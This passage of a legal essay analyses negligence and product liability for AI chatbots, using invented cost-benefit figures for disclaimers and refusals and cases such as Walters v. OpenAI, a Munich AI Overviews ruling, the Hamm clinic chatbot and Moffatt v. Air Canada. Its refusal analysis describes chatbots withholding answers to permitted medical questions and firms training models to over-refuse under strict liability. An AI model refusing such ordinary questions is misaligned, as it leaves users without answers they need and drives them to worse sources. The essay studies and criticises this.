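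Courts use the formula much less than law textbooks suggest. Wright (2003) reports in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* that Hand mentioned this kind of test in only eleven opinions and never applied it to decide whether someone was negligent. That seems slightly overstated given the barge case, where he discussed both the likelihood of an accident and the burden of preventing one. But Wright's counts are hard to dismiss. Federal appeals courts cited the case only 57 times in its first 55 years, and 25 of those citations came from one court, where two judges who favored economic analysis wrote nearly all of them.

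Jurors rarely see the formula either. Under the standard California instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. The likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of preventing it are still the obvious things to argue about, so the formula is useful for organizing the argument.

### The risk-utility test for products

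If the chatbot counts as a product, a court makes a similar comparison about its design, called the risk-utility test. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, as quoted in FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe".

An older test is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. About half of US states have dropped or restricted that test in favor of risk-utility, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024). The older test would be awkward to apply to chatbots, since users may expect some errors without knowing which ones. The Restatement keeps consumer expectations as one factor in the risk-utility balance.

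States divide the burden of proof differently. Under the California instruction on risk-utility, the claimant must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how grave and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and that design's cost and other disadvantages. The model charge from the New Jersey Courts requires the claimant to show that the company omitted an alternative that was "practical, feasible, and safer overall". If nobody knows how often a chatbot is wrong about medicines, the missing evidence weakens the company's case in California and the claimant's case in New Jersey.

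The words "safer overall" matter for refusals, which can send people to worse sources.

Ramakrishnan warns that focusing on design can distract jurors from carelessness in testing or monitoring. If the pharmacy's staff were supposed to review risky conversations and didn't, the software might have had no design flaw. A negligence claim suits such a case better because it covers everything the firm did.

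### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

A firm may reply that it took the same precautions as everyone else in its industry. The leading case on this defense is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Weather reports broadcast by radio twice a day would have persuaded a prudent captain to take shelter, and four other tows did so. The captains had brought their own radios, but neither worked, and the tugs' owner hadn't supplied any.

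Only one towing line provided its tugs with radios, but Hand still held the owner of tugs without them liable, because an adequate set was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection for barges that could do little in a storm. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device and that courts "must in the end say what is required".

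Hand's sentence went further than the case needed, because he found no settled custom about radios. Some tugs had them and some didn't. When some firms had thought a device necessary, he was willing to say that they were right and the others too slack. But later courts have applied the broader principle. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young. The decision is unusual, because courts generally judge doctors by their profession's customary practice.

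Common practice is therefore evidence of care, but not proof. If most pharmacies check their chatbots' answers against an interactions database, one that doesn't will find the omission hard to justify. If only one pharmacy does, its system is still good evidence that the check is feasible and affordable. If none do, the man on warfarin can argue that they all should have adopted the check, though he would need experts to persuade a jury that it would work.

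Developers had nearly stopped putting medical disclaimers in their models' answers by 2025, but that doesn't make leaving them out reasonable, and a return to universal disclaimers wouldn't prove that they were enough. A Georgia court credited OpenAI with leading its industry in reducing errors, but even a leading firm may have left out a cheap and effective precaution.

### Five precautions in numbers

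All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot answers one million questions about whether a medicine is safe to take.

- It wrongly answers "safe" to 0.5% of them, or 5,000 questions.
- Of those 5,000 users, 10% act on the answer without checking it, which makes 500.
- Of those 500, 4% are injured, which makes 20.
- Each injury costs $200,000, for a total of $4 million.

The other 995,000 answers are correct. Each is worth $5 to the person who asked, perhaps because it saves a phone call or a trip to the pharmacy.

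The firm is considering five precautions. A general disclaimer cuts reliance on wrong answers by 2%. A specific warning cuts it by 30%, but also deters 3% of users who received a correct answer. A source check halves errors and costs $0.50 a question. A targeted refusal covers the 5% of questions that produce 60% of the errors, perhaps those about rare drugs or people taking several medicines. A blanket refusal covers every question.

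After either kind of refusal, 20% of refused users turn to another source, such as an online forum, which is wrong 5% of the time. They act on its errors and are injured at the same rates as before.

| Precaution | Injuries prevented | Harm prevented | Value of lost answers | Other costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | 0.4 | $80,000 | $0 | Close to $0 | About $80,000 |
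| Specific warning | 6 | $1,200,000 | $149,250 | Close to $0 | About $1,050,750 |
| Source check | 10 | $2,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 for checks | $1,500,000 |
| Targeted refusal | 12 | $2,400,000 | $235,000 | $400,000 from 2 new injuries | $1,765,000 |
| Blanket refusal | 20 | $4,000,000 | $4,975,000 | $8,000,000 from 40 new injuries | −$8,975,000 |

The table leaves out the one-time cost of writing the notices and building the filters. It also leaves out the $12,500 gained when the source check turns 2,500 wrong answers into right ones.

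The general disclaimer passes Hand's test only because it costs almost nothing. It prevents less than half an injury per million questions, and 19.6 injuries still occur. If it also made users 2% less likely to rely on correct answers, users would lose up to $99,500 of those answers' value and the disclaimer would fail the test. Even if it passes, the firm has to explain why it left out the specific warning and the source check, each of which would have prevented far more harm than it cost.

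### Why only one of the refusals passes

The blanket refusal prevents all of the chatbot's injuries but causes twice as many elsewhere. Of the million refused users, 200,000 go to the other source, 10,000 get a wrong answer there, 1,000 act on it, and 40 are injured. The table leaves out the value of the correct answers that some of the 200,000 find. At $5 each, those answers would recover at most $950,000, far too little to change the result.

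If nobody went elsewhere, the calculation would be much closer. The blanket refusal would prevent $4 million of harm but withhold 995,000 correct answers, so it would pass if each correct answer were worth less than about $4.02 ($4,000,000 / 995,000). That might be true of a chatbot that people use out of idle curiosity, but it seems less likely for people deciding what to take for pain late at night.

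The targeted refusal does better because it withholds answers only where the chatbot is unusually bad. In the risky 5%, the chatbot gets 3,000 of 50,000 questions wrong, or 6%, slightly worse than the forum's 5%. On everything else, it is wrong only about 0.2% of the time, so refusing those questions would send people to a much less reliable source. The forum would probably also do worse than usual on the hard questions, but the targeted refusal would still pass unless the forum got more than 27% of them wrong.

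The costs and benefits can be very different for the firm. Suppose it were strictly liable, meaning it had to pay for every injury its chatbot caused, however careful it had been. By refusing every question, it could save $4 million in compensation. It would lose whatever it earns from the service, but its users would bear most of the loss from the missing answers, and it wouldn't have to pay for the forum's 40 injuries.

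Ramakrishnan illustrates this argument with questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A developer that is liable whenever a user misuses the information to harm themselves may train its model to withhold answers far too often. If it is liable only for unjustified answers, its interests are closer to society's. He accepts that legal costs and mistaken verdicts can make firms too cautious under negligence as well, so judges may sometimes need to dismiss weak claims early.

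A blanket refusal also comes close to not offering the service, and scholars disagree about whether negligence law can require that. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI, argues that negligence covers only the care taken in an activity, not the decision to carry it on. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company's duty can range from giving a warning to taking a drug off the market. He seems to be right about the doctrine. But on the numbers above, a claimant would struggle to show that the pharmacy should have withdrawn its chatbot, because more people would have been hurt without it.

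### Partial and combined precautions

A precaution can be worth its cost as a whole even though part of it isn't. In this example, though, both parts cost less than the harm they prevent. Checking only the risky 50,000 questions costs $25,000 and prevents 6 injuries, or $1.2 million of harm. Checking the other 950,000 costs $475,000 and prevents 4 injuries, or $800,000 of harm.

If the check cost $1 a question, the full program would still appear to pass, because it would cost $1 million and prevent $2 million of harm. But the second part, checking the less risky questions, would cost $950,000 and prevent only $800,000 of harm. Under the marginal form of Hand's formula, the firm should check the risky questions but need not check the rest.

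A British court might expect more. Wright cites research by the law professor Stephen Gilles, who found that British courts in negligence cases tend to ask whether a precaution's cost is disproportionate to the risk, instead of balancing the two exactly. Spending $950,000 to avoid $800,000 of injuries doesn't seem grossly disproportionate, so a firm that took the precaution only for risky questions would have a weaker case there.

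The source check and the targeted refusal have net benefits of $1.5 million and $1.765 million on their own, but their combined net benefit is less than the sum of about $3.27 million because they prevent many of the same errors. If the check comes first and halves the errors in every group, the risky questions produce only 1,500 errors. Refusing those questions then prevents 6 injuries, or $1.2 million of harm, instead of 12 injuries.

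The costs of refusing hardly change. The firm's users lose about $240,000 worth of correct answers, and the forum still causes $400,000 of new injuries. The targeted refusal is now worth only about $560,000, less than a third of what it is worth alone. Together, the two precautions are worth about $2.06 million.

If the firm has also added the specific warning, the refusal is worth only about $200,000, and it would fail a cost-benefit test if more than about 30% of the refused users went elsewhere. A pharmacy that already checks its answers and warns about the dangerous ones therefore has a reasonable case for not also refusing to answer, though a pharmacy with only a disclaimer can't make that argument.

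### Where the method fails

The calculation depends on error rates that the firm may not know. If the chatbot wrongly answered "safe" to 0.1% of questions instead of 0.5%, the total harm would be $800,000. The source check would then cost $500,000 to prevent $400,000 of harm, and the targeted refusal would cost about $167,000 more than the harm it prevented. Only the disclaimer and the specific warning would still cost less than the harm they prevented.

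A pharmacist could roughly estimate the rate by reviewing 2,000 randomly chosen answers, which should contain about 10 such errors at the higher rate and 2 at the lower one. It would be much harder to find out how many users act on an error or where users turn after a refusal, and the abstention rule also depends on figures that are hard to obtain.

The numbers may also have changed before a case reaches trial. Fathom, an AI policy group, worries about jurors judging what an AI company should have done years earlier, when the field was new and messy. A source check that costs almost nothing by the time of trial may have been slow and unreliable when the man asked about ibuprofen. Courts try to correct for this by asking what was feasible at the time, but a cheap solution is hard to ignore once everyone knows about it.

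Rare catastrophes are hard to weigh because the loss is so large that a small error in estimating its probability greatly changes the expected harm. One wrong entry in a database that many pharmacies share could injure 2,000 people before anyone noticed. If that has a 1% chance of happening each year, the average is 20 injuries a year, the same as from 20 separate errors that each injure one person. But there may be no past cases from which to estimate the 1%, and a small pharmacy chain could go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone.

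Bankruptcy also weakens a firm's incentive to be careful. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can spend $10 million to cut the risk from 2% to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. The third option costs $150 million more than the second and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so Hand's formula clearly requires it. But the firm can't lose more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability the extra spending would reduce its expected liability by only $20 million. He argues that negligence gives the firm a better reason to spend the money, because enough care may let it escape liability.

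The formula also adds everyone's gains and losses together, regardless of who bears the risk. A daughter may get $5 worth of convenience from an answer that puts her father in the hospital. Wright objects that most people think it unjust to expose others, merely for one's own benefit, to a substantial risk they haven't accepted, even if the benefit outweighs the risk. This objection is weaker when the person asking takes the tablets himself, though even he hasn't knowingly accepted the risk of a false "yes".

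Tests based on consumers' expectations can be even worse for third parties. Ramakrishnan describes a federal case in which someone turned fertilizer into a weapon. The court dismissed an injured person's claim against the manufacturer because the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect. By that reasoning, the father's claim would depend on what his daughter expected from the chatbot.

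Many people also object to putting a price on injuries and lives. If one of the 20 injuries were a death that the firm valued at $10 million, the total harm would rise from $4 million to $13.8 million, and precautions that had failed Hand's test could pass it. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), Judge Richard Posner applied Hand's formula to the case of a woman whom an intruder had assaulted in her hotel room, and ruled for the hotel. Brenner Johnson (2020), in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc.*, rewrites the case as a dissent and objects that courts often undervalue and misunderstand what a victim of sexual violence loses.

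A court can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing injuries directly with lost answers. The specific warning deters people from using about 5,000 correct answers for each injury it prevents, which seems easy to justify. A blanket refusal would withhold nearly 50,000 correct answers for each injury prevented, even if nobody went elsewhere for answers. Once people do go elsewhere, the refusal increases the number of injuries, so no value placed on an injury can justify it unless the new injuries are much less serious than those it prevents.

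A firm that makes these calculations may also be punished for them. Wright notes that companies thought to have traded other people's safety for their own gain often have to pay punitive damages. A memo showing that the pharmacy had valued a bleeding stomach at $200,000 could hurt it in court, especially if it had used the figure to reject a cheap check. This risk doesn't justify skipping the comparison, but it gives the pharmacy's lawyers good reason to make sure that the memo includes the benefits to patients as well as the costs to the company.

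Averages can also hide **differences in how people read an answer**. Suppose 100 of the 500 people who act on a wrong answer take blood thinners, and 15% of them are injured, compared with 1.25% of the other 400. The total is still 20 injuries. Suppose also that the specific warning persuades 150 of the 400 not to act but none of the 100, because it uses the name "warfarin" and they know their tablets only as Coumadin. Reliance falls by 30%, as in the table, but the warning prevents fewer than 2 injuries instead of 6. Adding the brand name would cost almost nothing, but a pharmacy that looked only at the average would not notice the omission.

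## How courts have treated disclaimers

In the cost comparison, which used invented numbers, a general disclaimer prevented less than half an injury per million questions. A firm may still want one, because a notice that changes almost nobody's behavior could help it win a lawsuit. How much it helps depends on the legal argument the firm uses it to support.

### Four arguments from one notice

Suppose the pharmacy's chat window carries the line "This assistant can make mistakes," and the terms of use add that customers rely on its answers at their own risk. When the man on warfarin sues, the chain's lawyers could make four separate arguments:

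- The chain never accepted responsibility for the answers, so it owed him no duty of care.
- With that notice beneath it, the "yes" meant only "probably yes", and a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken it as fact.
- Careful firms warn their customers, and the chain did, so it wasn't in breach.
- He agreed to the terms, so he gave up his right to sue.

Each argument needs different evidence. Whether the chain accepted responsibility depends on its dealings with the customer, and what the "yes" meant depends on the reader. To show that it took care, the chain has to describe everything it did besides posting the notice. The waiver works only against someone who agreed to it, so it would fail against a father who took the tablets after his daughter asked the question.

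Firms tend to combine these arguments into one claim, "we warned people", and judges sometimes do too. As a result, readers can easily think a court decided more than it did.

### The bank in *Hedley Byrne*

*Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964) is the classic English case of a notice that prevented a duty from arising. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was placing advertisements for a client, Easipower, and would have to pay for them if Easipower didn't. The agency asked Easipower's bank, Heller, through its own bank, whether the client was financially sound. Heller replied free of charge that Easipower was considered good for its ordinary business, but stated that the information came "without responsibility on the part of the bank or its officials". Easipower went into liquidation, and the agency lost about £17,000.

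In Hedley Byrne v Heller, the House of Lords accepted that a careless adviser can owe a duty to someone who relies on the advice, even without a contract and even if the only loss is money. But the duty depended on the adviser having accepted responsibility, openly or by implication. Heller, a bank, had refused responsibility in the same letter that gave the advice, so Hedley Byrne, the advertising agency that relied on it, lost.

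A chatbot's producer could try to use this reasoning, since it also gives information to strangers, often for free. The reasoning would fit best where a business asked a general chatbot about a customer's credit, saw a clear notice next to the answer, and lost money.

It fits the man on warfarin much less well. The agency was a commercial firm that could have asked Easipower for payment in advance, and it would have known what a banker meant by "without responsibility". The man is a customer whom the pharmacy invited to ask about his medicines, and his loss is a physical injury. In such cases, courts usually base the duty on the foreseeable risk of injury, whether or not the defendant agreed to be responsible. A driver, for example, can't cancel the duty to pedestrians by putting a notice on the car. Statutes also limit how far a business can rely on disclaimers, especially for physical injuries.

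### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The best-known US ruling on disclaimers and AI answers is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. Two years earlier, the journalist Fred Riehl was writing about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the whole document. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open the link, but produced a summary when he tried again. That summary falsely described the complaint as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025).

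Riehl was unusually well placed to spot the error. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things and had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. He found the accusation suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds.

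Under Georgia law, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason's first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's summary that way. She relied on OpenAI's repeated warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong and on Riehl's own experience of its "flat-out fictional responses". In a passage quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, she also cited ChatGPT's warnings to Riehl that it couldn't access the internet or the link, and that it had no information about the period when the foundation filed the complaint.

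The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make mistakes. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every false answer however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove that OpenAI had published the falsehood knowingly or recklessly. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to avoid such errors and warn users about them, and Walters called nobody to contradict this.

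The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no actual loss and wasn't seeking compensation for one. The law presumes a loss in some defamation cases, but his admission rebutted that presumption. He couldn't get punitive damages because he hadn't first asked OpenAI for a retraction, as Georgia law requires.

The lack of damage would have defeated his claim even if OpenAI had never published a disclaimer. The judge's reasoning about warnings still has some value, but another court can easily distinguish a case in which the reader believed the answer and the claimant lost a job over it. The order also doesn't bind other courts, because it is a trial judge's ruling.

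The order is more persuasive about ChatGPT's statement that it couldn't open the link than about OpenAI's general disclaimer. The statement concerned the document that Riehl wanted summarized, so it gave him a good reason to doubt the summary that followed. The disclaimer was the same for every user and every answer, and in the experiments, people who saw a general disclaimer behaved much like people who didn't. A reader who had seen only the disclaimer might well have believed the accusation, and believing it would probably not have been unreasonable.

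Cason's reasoning about fault is more useful for injury cases. A claimant who argues only that the firm knew its chatbot made mistakes will probably lose, as Walters did. Walters offered no evidence of an omitted precaution comparable to the pharmacy's failure to check for drug interactions.

Goldman considers the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons. He notes that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation liability, they would end this type of lawsuit. He is also uneasy about measuring care by industry standards, because OpenAI is big enough to effectively set them, smaller firms may lack the resources to meet them, and disputes over what they are can be expensive. These concerns would also apply to a negligence claim, although a court can find that a whole industry has been too slow to adopt a precaution, as *The T.J. Hooper* shows.

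### Whether "may be wrong" excuses an accusation

In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters's lawyers responded to the disclaimers by comparing OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who admits to not knowing whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. They argued that libel law would be very different if a few disclaimers were enough.

Eugene Volokh made a similar argument in *Large Libel Models?* two years before the ruling. In his view, a company can't excuse a false accusation by warning that its output may be wrong. Libel law has long held people responsible for passing on rumors, even when they admit they can't vouch for them. A listener who hears that a treasurer may have stolen money is likely to think less of the treasurer, and may hire somebody else to be safe. AI companies also promote their systems as generally reliable,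 which makes it harder for them to argue that nobody should take the answers seriously.

Volokh adds that an agreement between OpenAI and its users can't bind the person accused. Walters hadn't accepted any terms by being the subject of somebody else's question. This seems plainly right as a response to the waiver argument, but it doesn't answer the argument about meaning. If a notice made readers treat an accusation as fiction, the accusation wouldn't harm the person's reputation, whether or not they had agreed to the notice.

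OpenAI came close to arguing that its notices had that effect. AEI compares this argument with a Supreme Court case in which the minister Jerry Falwell sued over a magazine's parody advertisement. Falwell couldn't treat the advertisement as a factual claim because it was an obvious, if offensive, joke. But people read a parody to be amused, whereas Riehl had asked for a summary of a real legal document. Treating every ChatGPT answer as fiction would also be hard to reconcile with how hundreds of millions of people use it.

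On the facts of *Walters*, the judge was probably right about the reader, because Riehl had strong reasons for doubt apart from the general disclaimer. Volokh's argument is stronger when an ordinary reader has only that disclaimer to go on.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

A German court took a much stricter approach a year later, in a case about Google's AI-written search summaries. In January 2026, searches combined the name of a publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam", as Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overviews answered "Yes" and connected the business with companies that trick people into paid subscriptions. They also described typical tricks and advised readers what to do. The first source they cited, a law firm's article about other companies, didn't mention the publisher.

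The publisher and a related company complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information. A search on February 10 had still produced a similar text.

In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, the Munich Regional Court I granted most of the injunction the companies wanted. Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros each time it repeats one of the banned statements. In Germany, search engines have usually been liable for other people's content only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court held that this protection didn't apply to the AI Overviews because they were Google's own statements.

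The court gave several reasons. The overviews used their own wording and structure, whereas an ordinary results page shows links and short extracts. More importantly, they contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google offered the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. It could also have compared the overviews with their sources without contacting the page owners. If Google weren't responsible, the companies might have had nobody to sue, since no website had made the accusations.

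Google argued that sensible users could follow the links and know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this normally doesn't excuse a false statement. They drew on German cases about people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete claim on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. An AI Overview is similarly complete, and the court noted that the ones in this case contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check them.

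The court added that Google's argument would make AI Overviews considerably less useful, since everyone would have to accept that they were unreliable and that users had to check every link. This slightly overstates the problem, because people can find a rough summary useful even if they check the parts that matter. But Google still can't easily promote a feature that saves people from reading the links and then defend it by arguing that they should have read them.

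The court didn't decide whether a prominent warning on the overviews would have changed the outcome, but it probably wouldn't have helped Google much. The injunction didn't require fault, so Google couldn't have avoided it by showing that it had acted carefully in warning users. The publishers hadn't agreed to any notice either. A warning would have had to change what the accusation meant, and a reader who sees "AI can make mistakes" beneath "Yes, this company is known for dubious practices" has still read an accusation.

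The court suggested that Google might have a duty to check an overview only after a complaint, but left the point open because the publishers had complained. It did not hold that Google must check every overview before anyone sees it. Google also won on two of the disputed statements. One appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw. The court refused to ban it, since free speech would suffer if speakers had to rule out every possible inference. A court hearing a negligence claim might be less forgiving of an answer about ibuprofen that didn't mention warfarin, because the danger comes from what a reasonable patient infers.

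Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (June 12, 2026) reported that Google would appeal. No appeal decision appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the ruling remains a first-instance decision on interim relief.

Other German courts have reached different results on related questions:

- In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.
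- The same month, the Frankfurt Regional Court accepted that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but it dismissed the case because the overview turned out not to be false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).
- In LG Berlin II (2026), decided four days after the Munich ruling, a perfume company failed to stop Google's AI from listing cheap imitations of its scents.

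Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) uses the Berlin and Munich rulings to illustrate an emerging debate, but the two courts answered different legal questions. The Berlin court wrote that Google merely created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. That was a trademark case, in which the perfume company had to show that Google used its brand names in Google's own commercial communication. A text can be Google's own statement without meeting that requirement. The perfume lists also summarized comparisons that appeared on other websites, whereas some of the accusations in Munich were invented.

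### The clinic's chatbot in Hamm

On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on the case closest in setting to the pharmacy's chatbot. Aesthetify, a German company offering cosmetic treatments such as Botox, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025, someone asked whether the company's two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. When asked further questions, it described them as specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that don't exist in Germany. Both men are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification.

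After a consumer association sent a warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. It then had an instruction added for the chatbot to respond neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter added to remove that word from its answers. Aesthetify admitted the error but refused to sign a promise to pay a penalty if the error happened again, so the association sued under unfair-competition law.

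Aesthetify first argued that it hadn't made the statements, because the chatbot worked autonomously, nobody controlled individual answers, and the website texts used to train it contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. The court held that the answers were the company's own conduct. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's summary, the decisive points were that the company was responsible for the tool and had enough influence over it. The added instruction and filter counted against Aesthetify on this point, because they showed that it could control what the chatbot wrote about the subject.

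The filter was only part of the evidence of control. Aesthetify also chose to run the chatbot and set its limits, so the court was not simply punishing the firm for fixing its mistake. A firm that left the error in place after the warning letter would be in a far worse position. The filter was rather crude because it removed the word altogether, which could suppress a true answer about one of the real specialists Aesthetify had advertised among its current and former staff.

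Aesthetify also argued that the false answers were commercially harmless, because people know that chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were accurate. The judges rejected this. They knew of no general experience showing that consumers think chatbot answers need checking. In their view, many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. They added that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it had expected customers to distrust the answers.

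The judges cited no surveys for this view of consumers, and the US polls on health advice suggest that it is too simple. But this doesn't help Aesthetify much, because a customer who only half-believes that Dr. Rick is a specialist may still book an appointment, and under German unfair-competition law it is enough that the false claim could lead to such a decision.

Aesthetify relied on what the public supposedly knows, not on a notice in the chat window, so the ruling doesn't show how the court would have treated a clear notice such as "This assistant can't confirm our doctors' qualifications. See their profiles." Such a notice might have prevented the deception if it had replaced the false "yes". If it had appeared below the "yes", it would have had the same problem as a warning about warfarin that follows an answer approving ibuprofen.

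The most useful part of the judgment for injury cases wasn't necessary to the decision. After holding Aesthetify liable for its own conduct, the court considered what would follow if liability depended on a failure to take reasonable precautions, and concluded that Aesthetify would still have lost. Patients considering a cosmetic procedure were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the company should have expected that the chatbot might invent an answer. Health care also calls for particularly strict standards. And since Aesthetify had fixed the problem easily after the letter, it could reasonably have done so before launch.

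That reasoning closely resembles a negligence argument, and a lawyer for the man on warfarin could use it. People who use a pharmacy's chatbot will obviously ask whether they can combine medicines, and the pharmacy could look up the answer. However, the court left open whether a firm would be responsible for a false answer that a user had provoked with a leading question.

The ruling isn't final. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. There seem to be no public reports of whether Aesthetify has appealed, or of any decision by that court.

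### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In a case where a customer had lost money, Air Canada made a similar argument about checking. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, even after traveling. The answer linked to a page on the same website explaining that the airline didn't give bereavement reductions after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the lower fare.

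Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal called a remarkable submission. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, had acted reasonably in relying on its answer. The airline didn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or check one against the other.

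The airline also mentioned its contract with passengers but didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a properly drafted exclusion would have worked. The decision mentions no warning on the chatbot itself. As a small-claims decision, it doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning about the link still seems sound, because most people follow a link to learn more about what they have just read and don't expect the page to contradict it.

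*Moffatt* is closer to the warfarin case than *Walters* is, because the person who received the false answer in *Moffatt* believed it, acted on it and suffered the loss. The Hamm case involved no such person, because the consumer association didn't have to find a patient who had booked an appointment because of the false title.

### Why the outcomes differ

OpenAI won in Georgia, while Google, Aesthetify and Air Canada lost. The cases differ in too many ways besides country to show that American courts accept disclaimers and German and Canadian courts don't.

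| | *Walters* | Munich | Hamm | *Moffatt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who complained | The man falsely accused | The companies falsely accused | A consumer association | The customer who got the answer |
| Did the reader believe it? | No | No need to prove it | No need to prove it | Yes |
| Remedy sought | Damages | An injunction | An injunction and 260 euros in costs | Compensation for the extra fare |
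| Was fault required? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Warnings to users | Many, some about this answer | None in the overview | None that the company relied on | None mentioned |

Only *Walters* tested actual warnings. In the other cases, the firms argued that people could have checked the answer or should have known that AI makes mistakes. Those arguments are weaker than one based on a disclaimer, because the firm hadn't warned the user. A court that rejects them could still give some credit to a firm that displayed a clear notice.

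The remedies sought explain much of the difference between the Georgia and Munich cases. Walters wanted money for something that had already happened, so he had to prove fault, and he couldn't get compensation without a loss. The publishers wanted Google to stop making the accusations, which a German court can order without deciding whether Google was careless. In Munich, evidence like that of OpenAI's expert about the company's efforts to reduce errors would have been largely irrelevant.

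A user can read a warning and decide to check the answer, but neither Walters nor the publishers could protect themselves that way. A disclaimer is therefore a weaker excuse in defamation than it first appears. In *Walters* the disclaimer worked because the only known reader didn't believe the accusation, so Walters's reputation hadn't suffered. If Riehl had believed ChatGPT and published the story, and a radio station had dropped Walters's show, the case would have been much harder for OpenAI, even with the same disclaimers.

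### Physical injury is a different question

None of these rulings settles whether a disclaimer protects a firm from a negligence claim over a physical injury, or how much care a firm owes to someone whose health depends on its chatbot's answer. Defamation law protects a person's reputation, and unfair-competition law protects consumers and competitors from misleading business practices. *Moffatt* did involve negligence, but the loss was part of an airfare.

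Even the German rulings might help an injured person less than they seem to. The Munich court needed no proof of fault because the publishers wanted an injunction. Germany's Civil Code ordinarily requires compensation for a bodily injury only if the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly. If the man on warfarin sued there under that rule, the holding that a chatbot's answer is the firm's own statement could help him show that the firm was responsible for the "yes", but he would still have to show that it was careless.

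The pharmacy's notice would then matter mainly as evidence of care, and the chain would do better to show what the notice achieved than to point out that it existed. If the chain's own tests had found that customers read the notice and called a pharmacist, a court could reasonably give it some weight. If the chain had only copied the usual sentence from other websites, the man could cite the experiments in which such sentences had almost no effect, and ask why the chain hadn't looked up his prescription.

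A more specific notice could help the chain more. Suppose the chatbot had no access to prescriptions and had told the man, before answering, "I can't see your other medicines, and I haven't checked for interactions." He would have had reason to doubt a general answer about ibuprofen, much as Riehl had reason to doubt a summary of a document that ChatGPT couldn't open. If the man had never mentioned warfarin, the chain could fairly argue that he shouldn't have relied on the answer. But in the original example he asked about ibuprofen and warfarin together, and the chatbot replied "yes." The notice would then contradict the answer, and the chain would have to explain why its chatbot had answered at all.

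## What statutes require and what contracts cannot exclude

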